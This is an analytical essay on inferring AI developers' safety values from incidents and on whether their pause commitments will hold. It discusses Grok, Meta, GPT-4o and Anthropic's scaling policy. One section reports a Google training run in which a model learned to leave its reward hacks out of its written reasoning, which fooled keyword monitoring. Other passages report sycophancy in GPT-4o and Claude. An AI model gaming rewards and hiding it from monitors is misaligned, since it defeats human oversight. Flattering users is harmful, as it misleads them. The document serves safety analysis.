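Knowing whose view prevails when a company's people disagree makes it easier to predict what the company will do. If a leader can overrule the safety staff at will, the company will act on his values, even if most employees privately think he is wrong. One of his decisions would therefore be a better guide to the company's next product than a survey of employees' opinions.

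The objection does limit how long the inference lasts. An old incident becomes much weaker evidence if the leader leaves or the company gives someone else the power to stop a launch. The objection is also sound when the person who made the decision was not in charge. If a single employee made the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt, as xAI says, that incident is mainly evidence of poor control over the prompt. It would be stronger evidence of xAI's values if managers had seen the change and left it in place.

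Meta's rulebook is harder to blame on a single person, because several departments reportedly approved it. That makes it better evidence about Meta as a company than about Zuckerberg.

### Pressure on every company

Developers compete for users and can lose them if a rival's chatbot is more permissive. This pressure reportedly influenced Meta's rules on romance, and Virginia alleges that it also influenced xAI's turn to sexual content. If any company in that position would have done the same, the choice seems to be better evidence about the market than about the company.

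People learn most about a developer's values when safety conflicts with its commercial interests. A company reveals very little by protecting users when it has no commercial reason not to. If it gives way under pressure, people learn roughly how much pressure that took. Competition explains why a developer was tempted, but not why it gave in if others under similar pressure held out. If Virginia is right that most of xAI's major rivals avoided sexualised images altogether, the market did not force xAI to allow them. Some developers also face more pressure than others. A start-up with three months' money left may have to choose between releasing a risky product and closing, but Meta would have survived without flirtatious chatbots.

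Suppose instead that careful developers give in to competitive pressure almost as often as indifferent ones, so that 40% of careful developers and 50% of indifferent ones have a policy incident. An incident then raises the probability that a developer is indifferent only from 0.2 to 0.24, which barely helps to distinguish one company from another. But if 40% of supposedly careful developers accept a serious danger to users when competitors do, it was probably a mistake to call them careful, and the starting figure of 0.2 was too low. A company that has an incident under such pressure may be no worse than its rivals, but all of them are probably worse than first assumed. Rules binding every developer would then probably do more good than replacing one company's managers.

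### Faults that reveal neglect

Developers decide what to test, how long to test it and which results can stop a launch, so a fault can reveal their priorities even though nobody chose it. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. Georgetown Law contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation", and concludes that the company released the update prematurely.

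I find this objection the most persuasive of the four, and it is easy to add to the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among developers that have this sort of accident, 80% of the indifferent ones had no test for the problem, compared with 30% of the careful ones. The accident alone raised the probability of indifference from 0.2 to 0.27, and the missing test raises it further to 0.5. That is well below the 0.71 for a policy incident, but much too high to dismiss the incident as bad luck.

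This kind of evidence is easy to misuse, because after any fault somebody can name a test that would have caught it. A missing test counts against a developer only if the developer had good reason to look for the problem, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. But OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy and withdrew the update quickly, which should bring the estimate for OpenAI below 0.5.

The contrast with Anthropic is also less stark than it looks. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, but that doesn't show whether it let the results block a release or used them only for research. Testing also didn't eliminate the problem. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.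 Anthropic evidently thought sycophancy was worth measuring, and that attention is evidence of its values. The sycophancy that remained four years after its first test mostly reflects how hard the problem is to fix.

An accidental fault reveals the most about a developer's values when the developer knows about it and keeps the product running. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American insurer, by the families of patients who had died. The families allege that an algorithm denied necessary care, and that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because the company expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the software was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

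If the allegation is true, the company knew the errors harmed patients and decided the savings were worth it, just as the lender's manager did after reading his tester's report. That decision reflects the company's values whether or not anybody designed the errors. OpenAI made a similar trade-off when it returned to GG, the earlier and milder version of GPT-4o, but its choice was far more defensible because nobody has shown that it expected the remaining flattery to do anyone serious harm.

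## What does each kind of incident show about whether safety commitments will be kept?

A developer that cares about safety may still break its promises because it doesn't notice when they apply. The most important promises are in safety frameworks, where developers publish how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. The strictest is the conditional pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it crosses a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

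Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. One danger in the current version is a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

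To keep such a promise, a developer has to notice that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer then has to act, which means giving up revenue and letting rivals catch up.

### Noticing and acting

The chance that a developer keeps its promise is the chance that it notices the danger, multiplied by the chance that it acts once it has. In a made-up example, an unwilling developer notices 95% of dangers but acts on only half of those, while an unobservant developer notices half but acts on 95% of those. Both keep their promise 47.5% of the time, but they need different remedies.

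| | Notices | Acts once it has noticed | Keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling developer | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| The same, with perfect tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with outside enforcement | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Unobservant developer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| The same, with perfect enforcement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with better tests | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

If a developer is unwilling to hold a model back, even perfect tests hardly help, and a regulator must be able to order it to do so. But enforcement is almost useless when a developer fails to notice a danger, because regulators can't enforce a rule about a danger nobody has seen.

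The chance that a developer detects a danger and the chance that it acts on the warning are not independent in practice. A developer that doesn't want to stop has a reason not to look hard, so poor testing can be a sign of unwillingness. The clarity of a warning also affects whether anyone acts on it. Suppose a developer gets a clear warning of 40% of dangers, a vague one of another 40%, and no warning of the rest, and that it acts on 90% of clear warnings but only 30% of vague ones. It keeps its promise 48% of the time. Tests that made every vague warning clear would raise this to 72%, even if the developer were no more willing to act on either kind of warning.

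It can be hard even to define what a developer should notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold would be crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

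ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a review of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI's own help explained much of the difference. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, though it sounds very close, because METR measured a narrower set of abilities than the policy covers and used a different baseline. Under a voluntary policy, the decision about whether the threshold has been crossed falls mainly to the company, which would bear the consequences of deciding that it had.

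### Which step each incident tests

Incidents caused by deliberate policy are mainly evidence about whether a company will act on a danger it knows about. Meta reportedly allowed romantic role-play despite its staff's warnings about minors, and its managers would have learned little more from better tests. In January 2026, xAI could see what Grok was doing to strangers' photos, and it kept the image tools running for subscribers. Both cases should lower our estimate of how often these companies act on known dangers.

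Accidental failures mainly show whether a developer notices faults. xAI found Grok's antisemitic posts only on the morning after the update that caused them. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 by the time it traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward signal. A developer's response also shows whether it will act on a fault once it finds one, and this evidence is often favourable. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. But users were already mocking the product by then, so OpenAI had much less to lose than a developer holding back a model that everyone expected to succeed, which is what a pause commitment requires.

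The launch of that update is relevant to both steps, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and also overrode the testers who sensed something was wrong. If the launch were purely an accident, better tests would be the only remedy needed. They might have turned the testers' unease into a number that was harder to ignore, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whose judgment to follow.

### OpenAI after the rollback

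In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, which were meant to help it notice the kind of problem it had now committed to act on.

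OpenAI has become better at noticing psychological distress among its users. In the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. (The Raine family alleges that its software did flag messages about self-harm.) The first signs of trouble were emails that Altman and other leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI published that figure, although it could easily have withheld it.

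GPT-5 was also a better model in this respect. OpenAI gave the main version of GPT-5 a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better), in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Outside researchers broadly agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

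The evidence on acting is more mixed. After OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering, some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

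Altman had announced that month that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations, lifting a 2021 ban on adult content. OpenAI said it would ask a newly formed council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, though it would have been more reassuring to ask them before announcing the plan.

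None of this broke OpenAI's promise of May 2025. A company can meet a usage target by making its product more useful, and many adults would like a chatbot that doesn't treat them as children. But by October OpenAI was again under pressure to raise usage, and the promise will be tested when a version does well on usage but an employee says it feels wrong.

Outsiders may never hear about such a test if OpenAI passes it, because launches that a company blocks are not usually made public. Bad launches become news, so the public record will make OpenAI look less reliable than it is. The company could correct this by publishing how many launches it has delayed because of a model's behaviour, and why.

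### Google's mistaken training penalty

In October 2026 Google disclosed an accident that had damaged its ability to notice reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch this behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

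Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. During a training run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

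If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start of training would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Ordinary accidents get past a developer's tests, but this one also made the tests less reliable. If a safety framework depends on reading a model's reasoning, such a fault could make every danger the framework covers harder to notice, and the developer would have no reason to think anything had changed.

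The disclosure is evidence that Google can notice this kind of mistake, because somebody there compared what the model wrote with what it did. It also helps other developers check for the same mistake. It is much weaker evidence that Google would act against its own interests. The run was small and not part of any production model, so Google had no product to withdraw, and it used the result to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Disclosing a comparable fault in a best-selling model would be stronger evidence that a developer would do so.

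Disclosed accidents should not count against a company. Suppose two developers each have ten serious faults a year and publish every fault they find. If one finds eight and the other finds two, the first will look four times as accident-prone, although its products are probably safer. If customers and journalists treat its eight disclosures as a scandal, it will learn to look less or publish less. It is more useful to know how long a fault went undetected, who found it, and whether the developer fixed it before anyone outside knew.

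### Grok 4's missing safety report

A company can keep some safety commitments without first having to detect a problem. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers committed to disclose what their models can do, name inappropriate uses, and be transparent about their risk assessments. xAI knew it was launching its flagship model, Grok 4, in July 2025, so whether it published a safety report at launch depended only on its willingness to act. It did not publish one, though doing so would have taken fairly little effort.

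Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. The company did not answer her questions about whether a report existed. Several leading developers had made commitments at the White House in July 2023 that included reports on all major new models. xAI had not joined them, but the Seoul commitments included many of the same promises.

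The best-known critics worked for xAI's competitors. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, by Al-Sibai, quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and said it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had their own problems, but said they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented their findings, whereas "xAI does not".

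Both men's employers stood to gain from the criticism, but anyone could check their main point, that there was no report. Their suggestion that xAI might have done no testing was weaker. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. If he was right, xAI had done more safety testing than its critics suggested, but it still had not been transparent about it.

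xAI was not alone. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised at the same summit, and Google also answered that it had tested the model before release. A late report was therefore common enough that it doesn't show much about one company. xAI stood out because it had no habit of publishing such reports at all.

xAI published its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, the company judged that Grok 4 posed a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. That judgement relied partly on safeguards in a system prompt in place "as of this writing", so it doesn't show how safe the product was in July. xAI also acknowledged that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack with planted instructions, which suggests that the critics had been right to worry.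 The report is much better than none, but it came too late for anyone to use it to object to the launch.

### Scoring companies on their promises

A more systematic way to predict whether developers will keep their promises is to check how well they kept earlier ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. An abstract of the same study gives an average of only 17% for securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

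The top score went to the company whose GPT-4o update is the standard example of an accidental failure. This is only limited evidence that such failures don't reveal bad faith, because the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that publishes a lot will score well even if its managers overrule its testers. A company with good security may score lower because it withholds details that could help thieves.

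The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence gathered up to early June 2026. Risk assessment is the domain closest to noticing, governance and accountability is closer to acting, and safety frameworks covers both. The companies discussed here received the following grades.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
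|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | F | F |

The three leading companies have the same grade for risk assessment and differ mostly in governance. Two of the reviewers' complaints are about what happens after someone has noticed a danger. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

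xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. By then it had published a fuller safety framework, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, "making thresholds effectively non-binding". If they are right, even perfect tests would not make that framework reliable. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI was one of the companies that did not return the institute's survey, however, so the reviewers had to rely on public material.

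The order in the table fits the incidents fairly well. Meta and xAI, the two companies with the clearest policy incidents, have the lowest grades for governance. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the reviewers knew about the incidents and graded companies partly on how they had handled them. The institute also campaigns for much tighter limits on AI development, so its reviewers may be harsher than most, but strict grading would lower every company's grade and would not explain why one ranks below another.

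### How the promise to pause changed

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as erosion of the voluntary system before governments have put anything durable in its place. The four include the company with the best-known accidental failure, one whose policy incident is unusually well documented, and Anthropic, which the reviewers ranked first. On the most direct evidence available, the kind of incident a company had did not predict whether it kept its pledge.

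Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

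The current version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Under it, the company promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
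- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic fears. That situation is probably also the usual one, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", a possibility it spelled out in April. This states an attitude, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

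Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all developers' safety promises worthless. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not break its rules by changing them. But a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep. The chance that a promise will be kept therefore depends on a third factor, the chance that it is still in force when the danger comes. Neither kind of incident shows much about this factor.

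A narrower promise can also make a company look more reliable while protecting people less. Suppose a developer will face 100 dangerous situations. If it promises to pause in all of them and pauses in 50, it has kept its promise half the time. If it promises to pause in only 20 and pauses in 19 of those, it has kept its promise 95% of the time, but the public is worse off unless it also pauses in many of the other 80. Anyone who rates companies on how well they keep their promises therefore also has to consider how much those promises cover.

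Outsiders can at least plan around an honest, narrow promise. If Anthropic was never going to stop while its rivals carried on, it is better for governments to know this now. But even its softer commitments need checking. Under the policy, Anthropic is supposed to publish roadmaps with concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but Cheng pointed out in November 2026 that its roadmap had no goal for alignment.

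On 30 November, Anthropic delayed a model, though it had not promised to. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it may extend. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

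The delay is evidence of some willingness to act, which one would not expect from a company that had just weakened its pledge. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not punish the company for it. Prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day the company went public, so the delay may also have been meant to answer its critics. But six weeks is a real concession when competitors are only a few months behind.

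An earlier decision fits a pause commitment better. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently held back the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. The company tested its safeguards, found a shortfall and delayed release, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure. However, this is the company's own account, and outsiders don't know how many weak test results it let pass.

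### From chatbots to catastrophic risks

Outsiders know of very few cases. If a company acted on two of four known serious warnings, its true rate of acting on such warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Even this range assumes the known warnings are typical, but journalists mostly hear about the ones a company ignored.

Almost all the incidents also come from consumer products, whereas safety frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, and different staff may handle the two under different rules. OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks, and it had extensive tests for whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's failure to catch sycophancy therefore does not show that it would miss a model that could help make a weapon.

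Evidence about whether a company acts on warnings probably applies better to catastrophic risks, because the decision to stop an important launch tends to reach the same few executives whatever the danger is. If they can override the people who review catastrophic risks, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers say OpenAI's can, it is relevant that they or their deputies overrode the people who reviewed ChatGPT's tone. They might well take a warning about a biological weapon more seriously than a feeling that a chatbot is too friendly. But they would also have far more to lose by stopping. OpenAI could replace its sycophantic update with the previous version in a day, while a developer that pauses its best model may lose months to its competitors.

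Public complaints also help developers correct faults in consumer products. Millions of people used GPT-4o and Grok, and they complained within hours, so the developers learned of each fault and had a commercial reason to fix it. A safety framework cannot count on such complaints, because a model that could help someone make a weapon, or that had learned to hide its shortcuts, might give users nothing to complain about. The developer would have to find the danger by itself and then stop while its customers were still happy with the product.
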